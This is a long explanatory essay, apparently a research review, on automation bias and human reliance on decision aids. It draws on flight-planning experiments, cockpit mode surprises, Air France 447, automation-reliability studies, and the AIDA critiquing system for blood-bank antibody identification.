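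Another pilot, C8 in the on-request group, faced a similar choice and handled it better. He asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation and got the eastern one. He then sketched a western route, which also had moderate turbulence near the end, and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He chose this route after comparing it with another western one. A9 had rejected the western route because of the turbulence, but he might have been able to avoid it the same way, since his aircraft could climb to 33,000 feet.

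A9's change of mind in the debriefing suggests that he had the knowledge to choose well but didn't use it at the right moment. The sketcher who went east also changed his mind. However, a researcher who asks a pilot to reconsider a route he rejected hints that the pilot may have chosen badly, and some of these pilots may have changed their minds only because of that hint.

### Rival explanations

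Psychologists have proposed more general explanations for why people follow bad advice from a computer. We can test each one by comparing its predictions about how people search for information with the flight-planning data.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. If automation bias explains the pilots' choices, those who could get a computed route should have opened fewer displays and worked out fewer alternatives. They did in Case 1, where only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the jet routes, compared with all ten sketchers. The on-request group fits the prediction reasonably well throughout. Over all four cases, its pilots opened the wind display 13 times out of a possible 40, compared with 25 for the sketchers and 22 for the automatic group.

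The automatic group in Case 3 does not fit this explanation, because its pilots searched widely and four of them still chose badly. Mosier and Skitka's idea also covers errors of commission, in which someone follows a computer's advice even though other information contradicts it. A9 might have made such an error, but the term would apply equally well whether he had looked at every display or none, so it does not describe how he searched.

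Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer to pull later judgements towards it. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25% among those who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen 65.

A9 started from the computer's answer, which is consistent with anchoring. But people who anchor on a number typically adjust it too little, and the nine pilots who explored widely in Case 3 looked for routes in a different direction instead of making small adjustments to the eastern one.

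A looser version of anchoring fits A9 better. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, raises the possibility that early advice affects how people represent a problem by drawing their attention to particular cues or goals. A9 began by asking how to get through scattered storms to San Antonio. Once the computer's route was on the screen, he may have asked only whether he could find a better one. The sketchers' final routes in Case 3 varied more than those of the other groups, as this idea predicts, but people drawing freehand will produce more varied routes anyway.

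The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation based on attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which people fail to monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but they proposed a single model for both. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The pilots in the flight-planning experiment had only one task, so complacency in this sense probably doesn't explain what they did. It might be a much better explanation for a crew who also had to fly the aircraft and talk to controllers.

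Attention could still matter, because a person can open a display and take in very little of it. All ten pilots in the automatic group opened the radar display in Case 3, but if some barely glanced at the gap between the two storms, they would have missed the danger. Layton and colleagues couldn't check this, because they recorded which displays a pilot opened but not where on the screen he looked.

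### What eye movements reveal

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study, tracked radiologists' eyes as they read chest X-rays with and without boxes that marked suspicious areas. With the boxes, they found the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer. They also spent longer on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs.

That paper contrasts its results with a study by Gommers and colleagues, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms at several centres. With AI support, those readers also spent longer looking at the lesions, but they covered less of the breast. Their diagnoses were nevertheless more accurate.

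In both studies, readers looked at the lesion longer when they had the computer's help. The effect on the rest of their search differed between the studies, much as the effect of automatic suggestions differed between Case 1 and Case 3. The mammogram result also shows that a narrower search isn't harmful in itself. If the computer usually marks the right place, a reader may lose nothing by spending less time elsewhere. A narrower search becomes dangerous when the computer misses a lesion, because the reader then has to find it in the part of the image that now gets less attention.

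Eye tracking still can't show what someone is thinking. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, found no gaze pattern that held across different kinds of AI-generated material. The review did not treat longer viewing as a sign of understanding or trust unless other evidence supported it. An eye tracker could have shown whether A9 looked at the storms on either side of the eastern route, but not whether he wondered if they would merge.

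*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes visual attention as a sign of justified suspicion, because people may sense that something could be wrong without being able to explain it. If so, the silence of many pilots about the forecast in Case 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because some may have felt uneasy about the computer's route but accepted it without saying so.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians, most of them nurses, judged AI recommendations about short written cases. On average, they trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones. This doesn't establish that they followed advice they distrusted, because the low average may have come mainly from the decisions in which they rejected the advice. The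 paper suggests that someone might accept a wrong recommendation because it sounds plausible, because it is hard to verify independently, or because accepting it saves effort, the only one of these reasons that amounts to taking a shortcut.

Experiments are more useful to designers when they change what the computer shows and then track whether people go back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* takes this approach with chest X-rays. It argues that a reader's final decision to accept or reject advice doesn't reveal whether they looked at the image again, and reports that explanations they can verify against the image encourage them to do so. A9's case suggests that the explanation must also direct the person to the part of the evidence where the computer is weak. He could easily have verified an explanation that the eastern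 route had no forecast turbulence, but it would have made him more confident in a bad route.

### Does "overreliance" explain anything?

Layton and colleagues wrote that "overreliant" and "overtrusting" are "rather shallow labels". Philip Smith, who worked on the flight-planning experiment at Ohio State University, returned to the argument in a 2018 book chapter, *Making brittle technologies useful*. He examined researchers' use of the labels "compliance" and "overreliance" for people using brittle technology, and argued for studying how the task, its setting and the tool's design together affect a person's attention, perception, memory and problem solving.

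The complaint is partly that "overreliance" is a circular explanation, because it restates the result without giving a cause. A researcher might say that four pilots took the eastern route because they relied too much on the computer, but the researcher's only evidence is that they took the eastern route.

Blaming too much trust in the computer can also suggest the wrong remedy, such as warning users that it makes mistakes and telling them to check its answers. Most of the pilots who went east had already compared the computer's route with another one. A general warning might have led them to check the turbulence again, but they needed something that would make them think about the forecast. Trust in a suggestion also can't explain why one sketcher chose the same route when the computer had suggested nothing.

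The label is useful as a measurement. Researchers have to establish that a harm exists and how large it is before they can explain it, and it helps to have an outcome they can count in the same way for flight plans and X-rays. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about listings from the German market, sorts each decision into one of four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the participant followed it. The study calls following a wrong AI "detrimental adherence" and records it as a yes or no for each decision made with wrong advice.

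Such counts can reveal a serious problem before anyone understands its cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would want to know that even if nobody could explain it. Policy advisers also need a short name for the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "automation bias" to warn about harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

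*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, puts over-reliance, automation bias and confirmation bias into one group of ten studies, so the count alone doesn't identify which problem led an expert to accept a poor suggestion. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes, and a doctor can do that without a computer. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

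A count of "detrimental adherence" still cannot show overreliance without an unaided baseline, and even with one it would not distinguish people who reached the same choice in different ways. A pilot who accepted the eastern route at first sight would get the same score as A9. Telling that pilot to look at the alternatives might have changed his decision, but A9 had already looked at them.

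## What happens when automation acts unpredictably or hands back control?

The pilots who chose the eastern route to San Antonio had time to study it, and the flight did not change course until they agreed. An autopilot moves the controls itself, so a person has to notice what it is doing before they can correct it. If it switches off, they have to take over an aircraft that is already moving. The same is true of automation that drives a car or regulates a chemical process.

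### Pilots and the flight-management system

A flight-management system can fly an airliner for most of its journey. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots could type in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds, or dial in a single target, such as a heading, on a separate panel. They also chose a mode, a setting that determines which targets the system follows and how. Pilots had at least five ways to change altitude. The system could also change modes without a command, when it reached a target or when the aircraft was getting too slow or too fast.

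Nadine Sarter and David Woods at Ohio State University sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline to find out how well they understood the automation (Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

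In one of the stories, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer commanded a drop of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

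This was an automation surprise, in which automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The equipment was working, but the computer was using an altitude that the pilots had forgotten they had given it.

Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, a pilot might set a fixed rate of climb that was too high for the engines to sustain. When the airspeed fell out of its permitted range, the system would switch to a different climb mode, and the rate of climb could change dramatically.

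Sarter and Woods then tested twenty pilots in a simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, averaging about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on tasks that depended on knowing how the system worked.

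| Task | What went wrong | Pilots, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | Did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle | 16 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | Could not name both | 15 |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Did not know the altitude | 15 |
| Explain how to leave the approach mode during the final descent | Knew no method | 7 |
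| Start an automatic approach | Did not set a lower altitude first, so the aircraft stayed level | 8 |

The mistake about the abandoned take-off could be dangerous because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again while he is trying to stop. When the observer asked directly about disconnecting it, three of the sixteen realised that they had left it out. However, these pilots were only describing the procedure, and some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand.

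The eight pilots whose aircraft stayed level had switched on the approach mode without meeting one of its conditions, and they were surprised when the descent did not begin. Having this many modes also makes mode errors more likely, in which someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. For example, a pilot might type in a new altitude and expect the aircraft to go there while the system is still taking its targets from the separate panel. Eleven times in the simulator, a pilot entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots, so practice seems to have helped with this kind of slip.

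It helped less with understanding. Sarter and Woods had also watched ten crews in training and seen them learn "recipes" for operating the system. A pilot who could describe what the throttles did in a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an abandoned one. Some pilots also didn't know they had these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the simulated flight. On an ordinary flight, a pilot can avoid the parts of the system he doesn't understand and may never discover the gaps in his knowledge.

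The displays made the gaps harder to notice. During the approach, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise, even though they were looking straight at the display. Researchers later tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the labels showing the active modes, and they often missed automatic mode changes.

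The simulator study doesn't measure how often pilots misjudge the system in service, because Sarter and Woods filled the flight with situations that earlier pilots had found difficult. It also has no comparison with pilots flying by hand, who make other mistakes, and perhaps more of them. But it does show that experienced pilots can lack knowledge they would need in an emergency. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), Sarter and Woods later argued that this lack of mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem.

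### The escalation principle

Most of these gaps do no harm on an uneventful flight. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, offered a reason they matter so much when something goes wrong. A fault in a complex process causes further disturbances, so the operators have more to monitor, more possible explanations to consider and more people to inform, with less time for all of it. Woods and Patterson call this the escalation principle. If a computer is awkward to use, the extra work it creates tends to fall in the same few minutes.

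In one example, a controller saw the hydraulic fluid drop in one of a space shuttle's auxiliary power units a few minutes after launch. His team calculated that the leak was slow enough for the shuttle to continue to orbit. They then had to decide how to shut the units down. They wanted to protect the damaged one but also to learn more about the leak, so they changed the shutdown order to get better evidence. Meanwhile, they had to brief the flight director and the astronauts. Controllers of other systems wanted to know how the leak affected them, and engineers met to discuss whether the shuttle could still dock with the Mir space station.

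Mission control coped well, partly because its communication system created little extra work. Controllers shared open audio channels, so those responsible for other systems could hear about the leak without interrupting anyone to ask.

Automation often saves work when there is little to do and adds it when there is a lot. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called this "clumsy automation". A flight-management system does most of the flying during the cruise, when the crew have time to spare. Near the airport, a controller may change the route at short notice, and a pilot then has to look down and type in the change. The system saves a great deal of effort on average over a four-hour flight, but that average doesn't reflect the workload during the ten minutes when the crew are busiest.

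Experienced pilots seem to know when to use simpler controls. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, thirteen of the fourteen experienced pilots followed a radio course at low altitude with the simple panel, while five of the six trainees preferred the keyboard, which took longer and kept their eyes inside the cockpit. This kind of adaptation makes the flight safer but hides the keyboard's drawbacks from the designer, who sees pilots managing well.

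Expert systems ran into the same trouble when engineers applied them to fast-changing processes. Many could explain a diagnosis only after finishing it. By then, the operator might be dealing with new alarms, and reading the explanation meant looking away from the process. Woods and Patterson report that operators ignored such systems. In the early 1980s, the nuclear industry had abandoned an earlier attempt at automatic fault diagnosis, which had added to the flood of data that operators faced after a fault.

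The escalation principle comes from watching people handle real and simulated incidents, not from an experiment. Woods and Patterson do not measure how much the workload rises or how often the increase leads to mistakes. The principle would be hard to refute with a single case, since someone could always say that an operator who coped had good support. It is more useful as advice to test a system in emergencies as well as in normal operation.

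### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams found the flight recorders two years later, and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 02:10 UTC, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot needs a valid airspeed, so it disconnected, as did the automatic thrust control.

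Without reliable speeds, the flight-control computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which did not protect against stalls. Normally, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, however hard he pulls back on the stick. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

The crew heard the warning that the autopilot had disconnected and saw the indicated speed fall sharply. The altitude reading also dropped by about 300 feet, although the aircraft had not descended, because the computer used the false airspeed to correct the reading. Messages on a screen listed several consequences of the fault, including the change to alternate law, but none mentioned the blocked probes. The pilots had to work out that the speeds were wrong, that the aircraft was flying normally, and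 that the computers would no longer prevent a stall. They also had to fly by hand at high altitude, which neither co-pilot had trained for in these circumstances.

The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust until the readings return. The ice cleared within about a minute. By then, the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stalled soon afterwards.

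The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, even though the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the measured speed was below 60 knots, the computers did not use the sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the air, and the warning could not sound without them. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning started again, which would have confused almost anyone. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, with almost no time to find out what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later. The recording contains no sign that any of the pilots had identified the stall.

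The BEA considered several reasons for this. The pilots had little experience of stall warnings, and the first ones were so brief that they might have seemed false. The crew may have thought they were flying too fast, because shaking can be a symptom of both excessive speed and a stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. The BEA thought the flight director might have led the crew to believe their actions were correct.

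This escalation happened within four and a half minutes. Each wrong action created new readings to interpret, while the equipment added alarms, changed the control mode and sometimes displayed guidance that made things worse. The autopilot did what its designers intended. It failed obviously, as Bainbridge had recommended, but the crew could tell only that it had stopped, not why.

Readers of the BEA's report can easily be too hard on the crew, because they know from the first page that the aircraft stalled. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) warned in *Behind Human Error* that knowing the outcome of an accident biases how people judge the decisions that led to it.

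The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier incidents in which A330s or similar Airbuses lost their airspeed readings during the cruise, and every crew kept control. These incidents suggest that a sudden handover of this kind does not usually end in disaster. The accident shows how one can fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Does unreliable automation keep people alert?

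The crew of flight 447 had rarely, if ever, had to deal with an autopilot that stopped like this. Such reliability may make pilots less attentive. *What Were They Thinking* (Werfelman, 2014) reported a study which found that pilots' minds tended to wander when a flight was going smoothly. If so, automation that made more mistakes might keep its users more attentive.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993. Their volunteers, who were not pilots, used a joystick to keep a target centred, managed a set of fuel tanks and monitored some engine gauges. A computer was supposed to detect and correct faults on the gauges, but the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The computer caught 14 of 16 faults in every ten-minute block for one group and 9 of 16 for another. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

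Volunteers whose computer's reliability varied caught 82% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer's reliability was constant caught 33%. If we assume each average applies to everyone in its group, we can use these figures to estimate how many faults both the person and the computer missed.

| Computer's reliability | Missed by the computer, per 16 faults | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
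| Constant, 14 of 16 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Constant, 9 of 16 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Switching between the two | 4.5 on average | 0.8 |

On this estimate, joint performance was best with a computer that was considerably worse than the best one. Joint performance was worst with the computer that was constantly poor, so unreliability alone doesn't explain the benefit. People may have paid more attention to the first computer because its performance kept changing.

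The finding suggests that unpredictable automation can sometimes help, but it does not mean that designers should add random faults. The computer missed at least one fault in eight, far more than any airline would accept. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers only the gauges to watch, the volunteers caught nearly all of the missed faults whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Reducing the volunteers' other work would therefore have had the same benefit without making the computer worse.

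The kind of unpredictability also matters. When the automation missed a fault, the volunteers could see it on a gauge and knew how to correct it. A 737 pilot may be watching closely and still not know why the aircraft fails to descend. Unreliability can encourage people to look, but this helps only if they can understand what they see and have time to act.

Faults also affect whether people are willing to use automation. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. The volunteers could control the pumps and heater by hand or let automatic controllers do it, and they rated their trust in the system after each run. Lee and Moray then introduced faults in a pump. Trust fell, then recovered over later runs, more slowly than the plant's output did.

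Lee and Moray described this with an equation in which trust after one run depends partly on trust after the run before, as well as on the plant's performance and the size of any fault. Suppose that 60% of a loss of trust carries over from each run to the next. A single fault that lowers trust by 20 points will still be lowering it by about 4 points three runs later, even if nothing else goes wrong. (The 60% is only an illustration.)

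They also proposed that people choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. A fault could therefore make an overconfident operator switch to manual control when the automation would still do better. Another operator who trusts the machine just as little might leave it on because he has even less confidence in himself. So a visible fault may improve monitoring but still lead to a worse choice between manual and automatic control.

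### Routine performance and performance at failure

These experiments raise the more general question of whether people perform worse when automation fails if it had been doing more of the job. Johnson (2025) describes the evidence for such a trade-off as clear, citing a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

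Automation has a higher degree, in their sense, if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over a later one. A medical system might only draw attention to a symptom, or it might also diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and operate the drug pump. The flight-planning tool took over a later stage when it proposed a route.

For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every increase in automation comes with a better result, −1 if every increase comes with a worse one, and about 0 if there is no pattern. The table gives the average tau for four outcomes.

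| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Main task after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people did better on ordinary tasks but tended to do worse when they had to take over. They also tended to have less situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on, and to report less workload, though the workload result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Onnasch and colleagues called the overall pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

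The trade-off seemed much steeper in the six experiments where automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose an action. The average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but only two of the six experiments measured the latter. The result supports the idea that people lose something important when a machine makes the choice, but two experiments are too few to show that the step from understanding to choosing is special.

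The averages have other weaknesses. Because the calculation used ranks, −0.34 doesn't measure how much worse people did. A version that made them 5% slower could produce the same tau as one that made them crash. Differences that weren't statistically significant counted as ties, so small experiments may have hidden real effects. Following wrong advice also counted as evidence of poor situation awareness, which makes that result partly true by definition. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

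To decide how much to automate, a designer would need to know how much the extra automation helps when it works and how much it hurts when it fails. The meta-analysis gives only the likely direction of each effect. Let p be the probability that the automation fails during a flight, g the gain on a flight where it works, and L the loss on a flight where it fails, both compared with a system that does less. The extra automation is worth having only if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. If it fails once in 10,000 flights, L has to be nearly 10,000 times g before the simpler system is better. Saving a minute on each flight would not justify a crash every 10,000 flights, but it might easily justify a few delayed landings.

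Its critics doubt that even the direction holds outside the laboratory. They argue that a nuclear plant or an airliner differs in kind from a simple experimental task, and that nobody can predict how well its operators will perform from its level of automation. Two of these critics later studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Researchers from the meta-analysis replied that the study did not properly test performance after a failure. I find that reply reasonable, but it leaves little direct evidence for the trade-off among professionals doing complex work.

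David Kaber, whose experiments were part of the meta-analysis, questioned how useful the trade-off was to designers. Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns.

Many cars can now steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, which provides a test with far more users. Vasta and Biondi (2025) introduced their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, by describing earlier findings as mixed. Some studies had found that automation moved drivers' workload away from a suitable level, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much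 more often when the automation was on. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second glance, so a driver who is looking elsewhere when the automation hands back control can travel that far before starting to work out why.

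## Does it help if the computer criticises instead of proposing?

The flight-planning tool proposed a route and left the pilot to look for faults in it. A critiquing system lets the person work first and then comments on apparent errors. Blood-bank technologists made fewer errors with such a system than with no computer help, and fewer than colleagues whose computer did part of the analysis for them.

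It is less clear that working first is what protected them. In experiments that vary when people see a computer's advice, those who see it later are often less likely to follow bad advice, but in some studies they are also less likely to follow good advice.

### How a critiquing system works

A critiquing system, or critic, needs a description of the problem, as any expert system does, but it also takes the user's own full or partial solution and comments on it. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, credits Perry Miller with first using the word "critic" for such programs in 1986. Miller worked on medical applications, and at least one medical system, HELP, already did something similar. It monitored treatment decisions and raised an alert when it detected a reason not to give the treatment.

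Irandoust argued that critics could in principle solve two problems with expert systems. One is brittleness. The other is that users must accept or reject a solution they didn't help work out and may not fully understand, as with Woods's imaginary consultant.

Whether a critic is less brittle depends on how it judges the user's work. Hagglund (1993) distinguished two methods in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*. A differential critic compares the user's solution with a standard or "correct" one, which it may have worked out itself. An analytical critic examines aspects of the user's solution one at a time and doesn't need a solution of its own.

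If the flight planner had been a differential critic with the same strict limits, it would have responded to a pilot's sketch of a western route to San Antonio by showing that its own route went east. The pilot would still have received the poor suggestion, but later. An analytical critic would not have proposed the eastern route, but it might have pointed out the moderate turbulence near the end of the western one, which was why pilot A9 went east. Neither critic would have mentioned the danger of flying between two growing storms unless its designer had thought of it.

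An analytical critic can be useful even when its designer knows only part of the subject, because it can comment on that part and leave the rest to the user. Hagglund noted that a complete critic is typically harder to build than a conventional expert system, because it has to find a good answer and also respond sensibly to many proposals.

### An antibody problem, step by step

Red blood cells carry antigens, molecules that differ from person to person. Someone who has been pregnant or had a transfusion may have formed antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If they then receive blood with one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the donated cells. A technologist therefore has to identify the patient's antibodies before choosing the blood.

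To do this, the technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens are known, and sees which samples react. The technologist works mainly by elimination. If a cell carries an antigen and doesn't react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, so the technologist crosses that antibody off and looks for one that explains the reactions.

The table shows a made-up example with four cells and three antigens (E, Fyᵃ and Jkᵃ). A person who inherits an antigen from both parents usually has more of it on each cell (a double dose) than someone who inherits it from only one.

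| Cell | E | Fyᵃ | Jkᵃ | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double | None | Double | Yes |
| 2 | None | Double | None | No |
| 3 | Double | None | None | No |
| 4 | None | None | Single | No |

Cell 2 rules out an antibody against Fyᵃ, and cell 3 rules out one against E. A careless technologist might then use cell 4 to rule out one against Jkᵃ. This would be a mistake, because some antibodies react with a double dose of their antigen but not with a single one. It would also leave cell 1's reaction unexplained. The correct answer is an antibody against Jkᵃ.

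With a critic, the technologist might cross off Fyᵃ and E on the screen and get no message. When she crosses off Jkᵃ, the program displays a message that cell 4 has only a single dose, so its failure to react doesn't rule out the antibody. She restores Jkᵃ, sees that it fits all four cells, and enters it as her answer. The program can then check whether she has enough evidence, for example whether the patient's own cells lack Jkᵃ, as they normally should if the patient has made an antibody against it.

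An assistant with the same knowledge would cross off Fyᵃ and E for her, and in this case it would be faster and just as accurate. But suppose the antibody is so weak that it fails to react even with a fifth cell that has a double dose of Jkᵃ. Applying the usual rule, the assistant would cross off the correct answer before she had looked at the cell. If she did the elimination herself, she might notice that the reaction with cell 1 was faint and hesitate to apply the rule.

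### What happened in the blood bank

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) compared these two roles for the computer. In a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists, one version of the system completed subtasks automatically when the user asked, and the other criticised users as they did the analysis themselves. The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors.

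A later book chapter by Smith puts the increase at 31% and ties it to cases beyond the system's knowledge. If these percentages are relative, the assistant's users made about 13 errors for every 10 that the critic's users made. But the later figure could instead mean that five more technologists went wrong with the assistant than with the critic, because 32 people split evenly make two groups of 16, and 5 out of 16 is 31%. That would be a much larger effect, but still an uncertain one, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 if the split was five against none and about 0.14 if it was eight against three.

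The study did not measure how well technologists performed unaided, so the assistant might have worsened their performance, or it might only have helped them less than the critic did.

In a separate experiment, the Ohio State group compared technologists who used its critic with technologists who had no decision support (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*). Across four cases, the group with the critic misidentified antibodies significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

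*Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), a fuller account of AIDA, separated the cases that the system's knowledge covered from one that it didn't fully cover. Technologists who used the critic stopped making errors on the covered cases. On the other case, some still made errors, though fewer did than in the group without the critic.

This is better evidence than the flight-planning experiment provides about its own tool, because the benefit is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence about brittleness is weaker because it rests on a single case that the system could not fully handle, and a critic might do well on one such case and badly on another. In the weak-antibody example, a critic that enforced the usual elimination rule would flag a technologist's correct decision to keep Jkᵃ on her list.

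### Which part of critiquing helps?

Working with AIDA differed from working without support in several ways at once. Technologists worked first, and the computer commented early, while a mistake was still easy to correct. The program also made checks that a technologist working alone might forget.

A simple formula shows what the checks can and cannot do. Let u be the probability that a person gets a case wrong alone, and d the probability that the critic catches such an error and the person corrects it. Let f be the probability that the critic objects to a correct answer, and w the probability that the person then gives way and changes it to a wrong one. The joint error rate is

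u(1 − d) + (1 − u)fw.

Suppose people working alone get 30% of cases wrong. Within its competence envelope, the critic leads them to correct 90% of those errors. It also objects to 5% of their correct answers, and they change a fifth of those to wrong ones. The joint error rate is then 3.7%. Outside the envelope, the critic may catch nothing. If it also doesn't object to any correct answers, people still get 30% wrong, the same as without it. But if it objects to 40% of correct answers and people change half of those to wrong ones, the error rate rises to 44%.

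An analytical critic that gives no messages outside its envelope is therefore fairly safe, whereas a system that makes suggestions outside its envelope gives wrong answers that someone might accept. But this is true only if people do their own part as carefully as they would without the critic. A technologist who has grown used to messages about her mistakes may take silence as approval and stop checking, though four cases are too few for that habit to form.

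People can rely too much on a computer that criticises their work, just as they can on one that proposes answers. In *Embedding Computer-Based Critics in the Contexts of Design*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues reviewed their experience with critics for programming, screen layouts and kitchen plans. Users who did not understand why a critic had made a suggestion tended to follow it whether or not it suited their situation.

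The same group's work suggests that timing matters. In one study, designers had to start the critic themselves, and they often waited until they thought they had finished, when the mistakes were too hard to fix. In a later study with the same design environment, a critic that displayed its comments as soon as it detected a problem worked better. If critics helped only because people commit to a complete answer before seeing the computer's comments, the earlier comments should have worked less well.

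AIDA's users also committed to one step at a time. A technologist who has crossed off a single antibody has little commitment to that decision and can easily reverse it. But she has looked at the relevant cell, which someone approving the computer's list of eliminated antibodies may not have done. The pilots who drew their route past the storms leg by leg differed in a similar way from those who looked at a finished route.

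The AIDA studies cannot separate these explanations. A further study could let the assistant do the eliminations but keep the critic's checks on the final answer. If errors then fell as far as they did with the full critic, the checks would account for most of the reduction.

### Changing only when people see the advice

More recent experiments test whether it helps for people to form a judgement before they see the computer's advice. That advice is usually an answer rather than a criticism, so the experiments do not test a full critiquing system.

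In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied cognitive forcing, designing a tool so that people have to think before accepting its answer. They asked 199 people online to replace ingredients in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for it or press a button to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People least liked the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be smallest for those who most need it.

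*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people judged defendants in criminal cases. Incorrect advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. The randomised experiment with trainee teachers, mentioned earlier, reported the same kind of protection.

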